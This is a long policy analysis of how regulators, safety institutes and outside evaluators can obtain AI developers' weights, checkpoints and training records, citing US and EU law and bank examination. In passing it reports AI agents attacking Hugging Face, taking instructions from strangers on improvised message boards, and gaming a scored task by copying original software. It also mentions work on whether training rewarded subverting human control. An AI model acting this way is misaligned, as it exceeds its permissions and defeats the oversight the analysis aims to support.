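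Five days before Media Matters dropped its case, the Supreme Court made early challenges easier. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed information that would identify donors to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a faith-based nonprofit, and First Choice sued. The Court ruled unanimously on 29 April that First Choice could sue in federal court (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision*, 2026). The subpoena was itself an injury because it could discourage donors, even though no court had enforced it, according to Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). The Court decided who may sue and when, but not whether the subpoena was lawful.

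A frontier developer would find these cases harder to use. Handing over weights does not expose anyone's donors, and losing a trade secret is not a First Amendment injury. Anthropic has the most obvious basis for alleging retaliation, because the Defense Department punished it in early 2026 for keeping limits on military use of its models. But the FTC sent demands to both Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in October, after both had disclosed break-ins by their agents. A court could easily conclude that the FTC would have sent the demands even without a retaliatory motive.

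METR would have a better claim if the FTC sent it a demand. It publishes criticism of AI companies and depends on people being willing to share information with it, so its position is closer to that of Media Matters. It would still have to show that the FTC was punishing it for its reports, or that the demand burdened its relationships more than the investigation justified.

### The strongest arguments and the safest order

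The government's best argument is that the order is an ordinary subpoena for unusual records. Congress has authorised the investigation, the water utility's pumps stopped, and only the company holds the evidence. The agency isn't publishing anything or making anyone express a view. Companies have had to give agencies secret formulas, designs and financial records for decades, and a secret's value alone has never exempted it from a lawful investigation.

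The company's best argument is that a copy of the weights, unlike a copy of a document, gives whoever holds it the whole product, and no court can undo a theft. The company can add that the agency could learn what it needs by running the model on the company's machines, so demanding a copy is unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. A judge might well accept this argument as a reason to change the terms of access, but it doesn't justify refusing access.

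An agency that wanted to avoid years of litigation would redraft the order.

| Change | Objection it weakens |
|---|---|
| Name the incident, the suspected violation and the reason for each item | The demand is vague, irrelevant or retaliatory |
| Test the weights on the company's machines, with security rules for officials | A copy could be stolen or amount to a taking |
| Ask first for reinforcement-learning tasks, scoring rules and results from the relevant period | The demand is too broad and exposes users' chats |
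| Demand existing records and facts, not the company's opinion of its model's dangers | The agency is compelling speech |
| Ban other uses of the material and disclosure to competitors | The agency is taking trade secrets |
| Suspend penalties until a judge has ruled | The company had no review before compliance |

The agency could reserve the right to return to court and request a copy of the weights if the company obstructed the tests. A judge who had seen the less intrusive method fail would be much more likely to grant that request.

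On-site access carries a separate, smaller constitutional risk. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, but its reasoning relied partly on owners accepting inspections in return for a licence or permit. AI developers have no such licence. A few weeks of testing would probably not be a taking, but a year's use of thousands of the company's chips would be harder to defend. The agency could reduce that risk by paying for the computing time.

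## Whether developers must keep checkpoints, datasets and training environments

A regulator cannot obtain a checkpoint or dataset that the developer has already deleted. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, partly on two large collections of books. Court papers unsealed in 2024, in a copyright lawsuit brought by authors, showed that OpenAI had deleted both collections in 2022 because it no longer used them. It is unclear whether the AI record-keeping rules that governments have since written would have prevented this, because they mostly cover descriptions of training data rather than the data itself.

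Developers also delete checkpoints for ordinary reasons. A long training run can produce hundreds of them, and most have no commercial use once the run has finished.

### What developers must keep in ordinary times

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to maintain technical documentation describing the training process, where the data came from, and how they selected and cleaned it. The article sets no retention period for this documentation, but a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model's release.

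The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring companies to preserve raw evidence. Companies must keep the technical documentation for ten years and the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and would not cover most chatbots and coding agents.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds duties for companies that sign it. Developers of the most capable models must investigate serious incidents and report the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. They must keep documentation of what they gathered for at least five years. The code says its lists introduced by "including" are not complete, so the AI Office could argue that a root-cause analysis should cover training too. But a developer could keep its written analysis and delete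 the checkpoints used to produce it.

The same chapter requires developers to keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release. Developers may also give the AI Office an evaluation environment to show that others can reproduce a test, but this option does not cover training environments. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a standard form for documenting a model, which is provided in the code's transparency chapter. According to Freshfields, developers must protect the information from unintended changes.

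California's SB 53 has a narrower rule. A developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The rule does not require the developer to document a particular training run or keep the run's output.

California's vetoed *SB 1047* would have gone further by requiring developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers would have had to keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years, and take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any critical harm, to that model. This would have helped show which model caused the harm, but not which part of its training was responsible. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to keep customer records for seven years, which might have revealed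 a training run that a developer had not disclosed.

Even SB 1047's rule on test records might not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because it applied only when a developer was about to release a model or use it for something other than training and reasonable evaluation. The rule also required developers to keep the instructions for a test but not the version of the model they had tested.

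New York considered almost the same rule in an early version of the RAISE Act printed by the State Senate. The Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 still required developers to keep detailed test results, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced that text in March 2026, drops the requirement and has the same five-year rule on redacted information as California.

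The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would preserve little more. It would require large developers to keep each annual audit report for as long as they deploy the model, plus five years (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would also let developers stop auditors from copying or keeping materials, and Illinois also lets developers restrict copying. Regulators therefore cannot rely on auditors' files as a second archive.

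| Rule | What the developer keeps | For how long | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years | Not yet in force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least 6 months | Not yet in force |
| EU code, safety chapter | Documentation of serious incidents | At least 5 years | Voluntary |
| EU code, safety chapter | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years after release | Voluntary |
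| SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same | 5 years | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 1047 | Test details and results | While the model is available, plus 5 years | Vetoed |
| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted audit report | While a model is deployed, plus 5 years | Bill |

None of these provisions explicitly requires developers to keep checkpoints, training datasets or reinforcement-learning environments. The FRONTIER Act might also stop states from adding such a requirement. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) says the act would bar new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. That ban could well cover a state rule on keeping checkpoints, although general laws against destroying evidence would still apply.

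### Duties that begin when an investigation is likely

US law punishes destroying evidence much more severely than poor record-keeping. Under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly destroys a record, document or "tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started, as long as the person was contemplating one.

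Stored model weights very probably count as a "tangible object" under section 1519. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fishing captain had thrown undersized fish overboard after an inspector told him to keep them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction under that section because a "tangible object" has to be something people use to record or preserve information. A drive full of weights or training logs is much closer to that description because it stores information.

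Intent is harder to prove. An engineer who deletes old checkpoints to free up space, without thinking of any investigation, does not break this law. A company whose software deletes them automatically every 30 days does not break it either, unless somebody leaves the software running to get rid of evidence.

In civil cases, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If it loses them through carelessness, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If it meant to deprive the other side of them, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it.

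Agencies usually remove any doubt about whether companies must keep relevant records by asking them to. The FTC's civil investigative demands normally tell companies to suspend routine destruction of relevant documents, so its October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic very probably included that instruction. Federal law also lets an official require a cloud company to preserve records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the government seeks a court order. This could protect checkpoints that a developer stores on another company's machines, but only for six months.

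In January 2026, before opening its formal case, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. The Digital Services Act expressly lets the Commission require large platforms to retain documents. If the investigation continues into 2027, the Commission will need to extend the order.

The European Commission has no equally clear power over general-purpose models. Its regulation on evaluating them contains no duty to preserve records. The regulation does allow urgent interim measures before a case opens, and the Commission could argue that these include an order to keep a checkpoint. But interim measures are meant to prevent serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, so they are poorly suited to preserving evidence about damage that has already happened. The AI Office can order companies to keep records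 about AI *systems*, but a developer might dispute whether that covers earlier checkpoints of the model inside a system.

A quick request for information may be the best substitute. Developers that sign the EU's code agree to report a serious cyberattack involving their model within five days of learning of its involvement. The AI Office could reply with a narrow request for the training scores and a list of checkpoints. If the developer then deleted the scores, the Commission would have a strong case that it had failed to answer the request. The case would be weaker if the developer deleted checkpoints, because the AI Office would have requested only a list of them.

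The lack of a duty to keep this material is more serious because a case can last for years, and a developer could lawfully delete the key checkpoint in the first month. Each request for information restarts the Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends the limit.

In Britain, a 2025 amendment to the Online Safety Act applies when a coroner notifies Ofcom of an investigation into a child's death. Ofcom can then require online services to preserve information about the child's use of them, normally for a year. This should preserve a chatbot conversation that the company would otherwise delete, but it does not clearly cover the version of the model that generated the replies, which the company may already have replaced.

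All these duties start too late to protect records that a company deletes before it notices a problem. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A subtler problem, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm in one in 10,000 conversations, might go unnoticed for a year.

### Reasons to delete

Privacy law gives companies a reason to delete data. Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only as long as its purposes require, and people can ask it to erase their data. The possibility of a future investigation is a weak justification for keeping millions of conversations. A specific duty under EU law or the national law of an EU member state would be a much stronger justification, because the GDPR allows processing that such a duty requires. A duty under California law would not qualify in the same way.

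Keeping disputed data is itself also a legal risk. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that deleting a dataset after training is safer than keeping it. Court-ordered deletion, including the FTC's model deletion orders, adds to the pressure to delete.

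Every stored checkpoint also gives thieves another target. An early checkpoint may be more dangerous than the finished model because the developer has not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests. Britain's voluntary cybersecurity code for AI calls for secure disposal of data at the end of a system's life, according to AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Keeping encrypted copies offline reduces the risk from theft but does not remove it.

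### What storage would cost

Cost is the weakest of these objections. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. To resume training properly, a developer also needs the optimiser state, which is mainly two running averages per parameter, used to calculate that parameter's next adjustment. A checkpoint that includes these averages and a more precise copy of the weights takes up roughly 12 to 16 terabytes.

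For several years, Amazon's US list prices have been around $21 per terabyte per month for large amounts of ordinary cloud storage and around $1 for its slowest archive storage. At those prices, the annual costs would be roughly as follows.

| Records | Size | Ordinary storage | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 checkpoints, weights only | 2,000 TB | $500,000 | $24,000 |
| 1,000 checkpoints with optimiser state | 12,000–16,000 TB | $3–4 million | $145,000–$190,000 |
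| Training text of 20 trillion words | 120 TB | $30,000 | $1,400 |
| 10 million transcripts of a million words each | 60 TB | $15,000 | $700 |

Retrieving files from an archive takes hours and costs extra, and images and video would need far more space than text. But even $4 million is less than 1% of revenue for any company that SB 53 classes as a large frontier developer. The cost would grow quickly if a rule covered every small experiment, because developers run many experiments for each model they release.

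An investigator also doesn't need every checkpoint. Weights alone are enough to test how a model behaved at each stage. The optimiser state matters for retraining, so a developer could keep it for only a few checkpoints.

### Why an environment is harder to keep than a file

Developers can preserve a dataset or checkpoint by copying its files, but a reinforcement-learning environment can also depend on outside software, websites and other models. An environment for training a coding agent, for example, might start a virtual computer, install dozens of software packages, let the agent search the web and use a second AI model to score the result. A copy of the task and scoring code will not run in three years if the packages have changed, the website has closed or the developer has deleted the scoring model.

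A developer can prevent some of this by saving the scoring model's weights and an image of the virtual computer with all its software. Outside services are harder to preserve. The developer can record a website's replies during training, but in a new run the agent may request a page that no earlier agent requested, which the recording will not contain.

An investigator can still learn a lot from an environment that no longer runs. They can read the scoring code to see what the developer meant to reward, then check the scored attempts to see what training actually rewarded. In OpenAI's case, where an agent copied the original software and scored highly, an investigator could spot the problem from a transcript and its score without rerunning the task. They would need the whole environment only to retrain the model with different scoring.

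### The comparison with aircraft

Proposals for keeping AI records often refer to flight recorders. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, two British academics, proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" that records what they sense and decide. The AI Act's logs for high-risk systems follow a similar idea. Such logs would help show what an agent did, but not how its developer trained it.

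An accident in January 2024 shows why investigators need both cockpit recordings and manufacturing records. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Congress later required recorders that keep 25 hours. Investigators also wanted to know who had removed and refitted the panel at the factory, but Boeing could find no record of that work. US aviation rules already require manufacturers to keep quality records for at least five years, or ten for critical components. Those quality records are a closer parallel to AI training records than cockpit recordings are.

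US rules also require an airline to preserve the wreckage and recordings after an accident until investigators release them. This duty applies automatically, without a request, which is probably the most useful feature for AI law to copy.

Developers can fairly object that the comparison has limits. An aircraft accident is obvious, but people may disagree about whether a model's conduct was an accident. Flight recorders store a small, standard set of measurements, whereas training records contain trade secrets and other people's writing. A developer that must keep everything it saves may also save less. US law gives aviation evidence protections that AI developers lack. For example, it restricts the release of cockpit recordings and keeps the investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

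### What a minimal rule would contain

A rule could meet most of these objections by requiring developers to keep a sample in ordinary times and to preserve everything relevant after an incident. It would need to do the following.

1. Cover any model above a set amount of training computation, whether or not the developer releases it.
2. Require a fixed number of checkpoints, perhaps 50, spread across training and concentrated in reinforcement learning. A fixed number stops a developer from complying by saving fewer.
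3. Require the scoring code, the scoring models and a record of the tasks used at each stage, with a large random sample of attempts and every attempt that the developer's own monitors flagged.
4. Require an inventory of datasets with a digital fingerprint of each file, but allow the developer to delete disputed or personal data if it records what it deleted and why.
5. Set a period, such as five years after the developer last uses the model.
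6. Stop all deletion of related records as soon as the developer has reason to believe that a serious incident has occurred, until a regulator releases them.
7. Let the developer keep the records on its own premises, encrypted and offline, with no new right of access for anyone.

Fifty full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take up at most 800 terabytes. Archiving them would cost less than $10,000 a year at the prices above.

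The fourth item sacrifices some evidence. If deleted data caused a failure, the inventory would show only that something was missing. Keeping everything would avoid that, but developers would have to hold pirated books and private messages for years in case somebody needed them. For failures that come from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI believes its agents' behaviour partly did, the tasks and scores matter more than the books.

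The developer should also send the fingerprints to a regulator when it saves the files. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the files' contents, and an investigator could use them years later to check that the developer's checkpoint is the one it saved at the time.

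## What government safety institutes and outside evaluators get by agreement

Most officials who test frontier models before release work at government safety institutes and have no legal power to demand access. They rely on agreements that developers are free to refuse. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began opening their offices to private evaluators. Some of these evaluators are due to see checkpoints and scored training attempts, which no regulator is publicly known to have requested.

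### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, so it cannot order companies to do anything. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes technical standards and does not regulate AI. In August 2024, under an earlier name, CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release.

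The institutes can get much more access than ordinary customers. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the UK institute versions of its models without safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI did not mention giving either institute training data, earlier checkpoints or weights to keep.

The access OpenAI described is enough to learn what a model can do and how easily someone could defeat its safeguards, but not to trace the model's tendencies to its training.

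### The case for agreement

An institute can test a model before anyone suspects the developer of breaking a law, and it can find problems that nobody has written down. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. A subpoena for every document about the product's flaws would have missed these two, because OpenAI did not know about them. Testing by agreement has this advantage over demands for documents, but not over the EU's compulsory evaluations, which could also find such flaws.

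The institutes also observe misbehaviour directly. The UK institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber tests. METR links to the report when noting that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

Cooperation brings practical help that an official might not think to demand. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions at some length. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in free computing and raised the speed limit on their analysis tenfold. It also switched off the filters that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from analysing material about hacking. A developer fighting a demand in court would have had little reason to do any of this within three weeks.

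### The EU's wait for Mythos

A regulator that depends on agreement may have to wait for access. The European Commission had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos model after the UK institute had tested it. In May 2026 Anthropic was restricting the model to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder reported that when a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesman avoided the question. The Commission may therefore have caused part of the early delay.

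An EU official admitted in AFP's report for The New Indian Express that the US export-control orders AFP linked to the delay could cause another. Export controls let the US forbid companies to send certain technology abroad or require a licence to do so. AFP did not explain what the orders required, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from them and how much from Anthropic's caution.

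Critics of voluntary access can fairly point out that the British institute, which regulates nobody, got access before the body responsible for enforcing the EU's AI law. But the export controls are a weaker argument for compulsion, because they could have blocked access under a formal order too. They might have applied even to testing on Anthropic's machines in the United States, since US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. An order would, however, have made Anthropic state whether it was refusing by choice or because the US government had forbidden it to agree.

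### What METR could and could not do at OpenAI

OpenAI at first offered METR and Redwood two days on its premises, from 29 to 31 July. The three investigators received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR believes the final set includes the vast majority of the agents involved. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

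They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. OpenAI had added one of them, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The day before, METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, the proposal's central questions were what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement did not cover training, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

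The restriction on training prevented the investigators from following up a promising lead. One researcher told them that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents took instructions from strangers on the message board. The investigators also could not look into whether the research model later helped to train products, for instance by generating data.

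OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

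METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this influenced how they drafted and edited it. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that they hid a finding. An official with a subpoena, however, does not depend on a developer's invitation to investigate again.

### The embedded evaluators

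On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

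The agreements that followed were better than those negotiations suggested. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether models secretly work against their developers and describes its project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

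| | METR at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people | Six people, four months |
| Training records | Outside the agreed scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Relevant datasets, training attempts with their rewards, and queries to checkpoints |
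| Main exclusions | Running the research model | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |

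Anthropic has three levels of terms for outside evaluators, and METR has the best. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Apollo's project comes closest to providing what is needed to attribute a model's behavior to its training. One of its two planned reports will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting human control. OpenAI also intends to have METR examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR would sample checkpoints from the run and set its own priorities within it.

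The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms of the access support his argument. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo cannot publish what those employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable, but there is an exception for intellectual property. Training methods are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets, so this exception is most likely to affect the evidence about causes.

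Apollo has the right to publicly describe the questions it could not assess, which could help regulators. If Apollo reports that OpenAI refused to give it the scoring rules for a particular period, an attorney general will know what to request in a subpoena.

Anthropic pays directly for evaluation by Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

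In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. California's whistleblower protections are a limited remedy because they are designed for reports to public authorities or within the company, not to private evaluators.

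### Giving the institutes legal powers

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said the government would make developers' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Britain still has no such law. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the government does not have to follow the committee's advice. Such a bill could empower the institute or the new regulator to demand access from developers.

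A law can establish a safety institute without giving it power over companies. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which US senators introduced in 2024 and Congress never passed, would have given the American institute a statutory basis but kept its testing voluntary.

With legal powers to compel disclosure, an institute could insist on the checkpoints and training records that developers now leave out, and it would bargain from a better position. No uniform rules govern outside evaluators' access, which leaves them in what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls a "lopsided power dynamic". However, a developer's engineers may talk less freely to an institute that can fine the company. Parliament could reduce this problem by letting the institute test by agreement and giving a separate regulator the power to step in after a refusal or a serious incident. It would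 then have to decide whether the regulator could use the institute's notes as evidence, because a developer that expected this would share less.

### What would show that agreement works better

OpenAI may soon offer a fairly direct comparison between agreement and compulsion. Apollo is due to study OpenAI's training by agreement, while California can use its lawsuit to demand evidence about some of the same conduct. If Apollo traces a harmful tendency to particular rewards, and California's lawyers get the records of those rewards much later or never, agreement will have worked better. If the lawsuit uncovers important scores or checkpoints that OpenAI withheld from Apollo, the case for compulsion will be much stronger.

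It would also help to know how developers respond to damaging reports. If an evaluator found that a developer's training had rewarded sabotage and the developer still renewed its access, that would be good evidence for the voluntary approach. One favourable report would be weak evidence, because the developer would have little reason to object to it.

Legal pressure makes the comparison harder to interpret. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI announced its four agreements at about the time California sued it. The announcement also came a month after the FTC's demand. OpenAI may have offered checkpoints partly because it expected regulators to demand them anyway. The July attack also gave it reasons of its own to want outside help. To separate these motives, researchers would need to see whether developers that face no investigation offer evaluators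 the same records.

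## Bank examination as a precedent for compelled access

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, wrote in a September 2026 article in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan that Dario Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he offered outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. The main difference from Amodei's offer is that a bank can't turn its examiners away. US law lets them see a bank's internal records without a subpoena or any suspicion of lawbreaking.

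### How examiners see inside a bank

Three federal agencies examine US banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC supervises national banks, and its main examination power dates from 1864. The current provision, 12 U.S.C. § 481 (*Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*), lets examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and question officers and agents under oath.

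Similar wording in an AI law would end most arguments about definitions. A developer can dispute whether a file of weights is a "document" or "additional information", but its weights, checkpoints and training environments are plainly among its affairs. Section 481 also covers a bank's affiliates. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the OCC can fine the bank up to $5,000 a day, and the bank risks losing its charter. A similar rule for AI developers would stop them from hiding research models in a sister company.

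Section 1820 gives the FDIC comparable powers and makes examinations routine. Examiners generally conduct an on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 for some small, well-capitalised banks (Wellman, 2025, *OCC Bulletins And Proposed Rules Provide Relief For Community Banks*). At the largest banks, examiners work on the premises all year. Hughes describes them meeting staff, reading internal documents and following daily operations. The OCC moves a bank's lead examiner after at most five years. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination faces up to five years in prison.

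Examiners must keep what they learn confidential, and a bank generally may not publish their findings either. Federal law also lets a bank show examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule for AI developers would be valuable after an incident, when a company's lawyers often run the internal investigation. METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes privileged documents.

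The secrecy is imperfect. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had read its officials' emails, including some with sensitive information about banks' finances. In July 2026 the three agencies agreed on ways to collect and store less of the most sensitive material, and promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours, according to the OCC's *Examinations* (2026).

### An examination of a model

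Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and spot money laundering. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC published guidance (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering) on the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. An examiner working from this guidance would ask for most of the records in the left-hand column below. The other columns give the closest equivalents at an AI developer and what an investigator could learn from them.

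| At a bank | At an AI developer | Use in an inquiry into training |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | List of models, checkpoints and training runs, including unreleased ones | Tells the investigator what to ask for |
| Development documents | Training plans, environments, scoring rules and the reasons for changing them | Show what the developer meant to reward |
| Data lineage: where data came from and how staff changed it | Sources and processing of each dataset, and the runs that used it | Narrows the search for data that taught the behaviour |
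| Validation by people who did not build the model | Tests of the weights by an independent team, with the raw results | Shows whether the behaviour recurs |
| Outcomes compared with predictions | Safety forecasts compared with logs | Shows whether the developer misjudged the model |

The model inventory may be the most useful of these. Under the 2011 guidance, it covered models in use, in development and recently retired. A similar inventory at OpenAI would have included the research model both before it attacked Hugging Face and after the company shut it down.

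Comparing outcomes with predictions can be very exact. A trading model might estimate a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three of a year's 250 trading days. If losses exceed the estimate on ten days, the model is almost certainly wrong, because an accurate one would perform that badly in fewer than one year in 3,000. An AI developer could forecast that its agents will try to escape a test in no more than one run in 10,000. If the logs of a million runs contained 900 attempts, the forecast would have failed badly, but the investigator would still not know which training task was responsible.

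A detailed review of a model can sometimes find a specific error. In January 2012 JPMorgan adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of a trading portfolio that later lost about $6 billion. The bank later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank and had received notice of the new model, but a Senate investigation found that they had not questioned the model at the time.

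An AI developer's closest parallel to JPMorgan's spreadsheet is a faulty scoring rule, which is often ordinary code that a person can check.

Bank examiners seldom run a bank's models themselves. They mostly check whether the bank's own validators did their job. An AI examiner who worked the same way would read the developer's test reports without running a checkpoint.

### What replaced SR 11-7

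The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version still covers development, testing, validation, outcomes and models bought from suppliers, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies also withdrew other documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

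The guidance that looks most like a template for examining AI therefore does not apply to a bank's chatbot. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that banks must still meet general risk-management expectations when they use such tools. Six months earlier, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had argued that the old guidance remained an effective foundation even as banks adopted AI, although the association wanted the agencies to clarify it.

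On 4 November the OCC published a separate framework for examiners on generative and agentic AI, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence". It gives examiners questions to consider, including whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions and whether it can see what agents run by its suppliers are doing, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a model once may not be enough if updates, prompts or outside companies later change its behaviour. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements.

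By June, examiners were already asking about banks' AI suppliers and those suppliers' subcontractors, sources told Reuters (*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, carried by CNA). By October, they were asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own set of questions and document requests.

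All this should produce good logs of what a bank's AI did, but it won't produce training records, because a bank that rents a model doesn't have them.

### Whether examiners can follow a model to its developer

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine some of the work a bank outsources, to the same extent as if the bank did it on its own premises. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia. Amazon let them read certain documents on its laptops but not take anything away.

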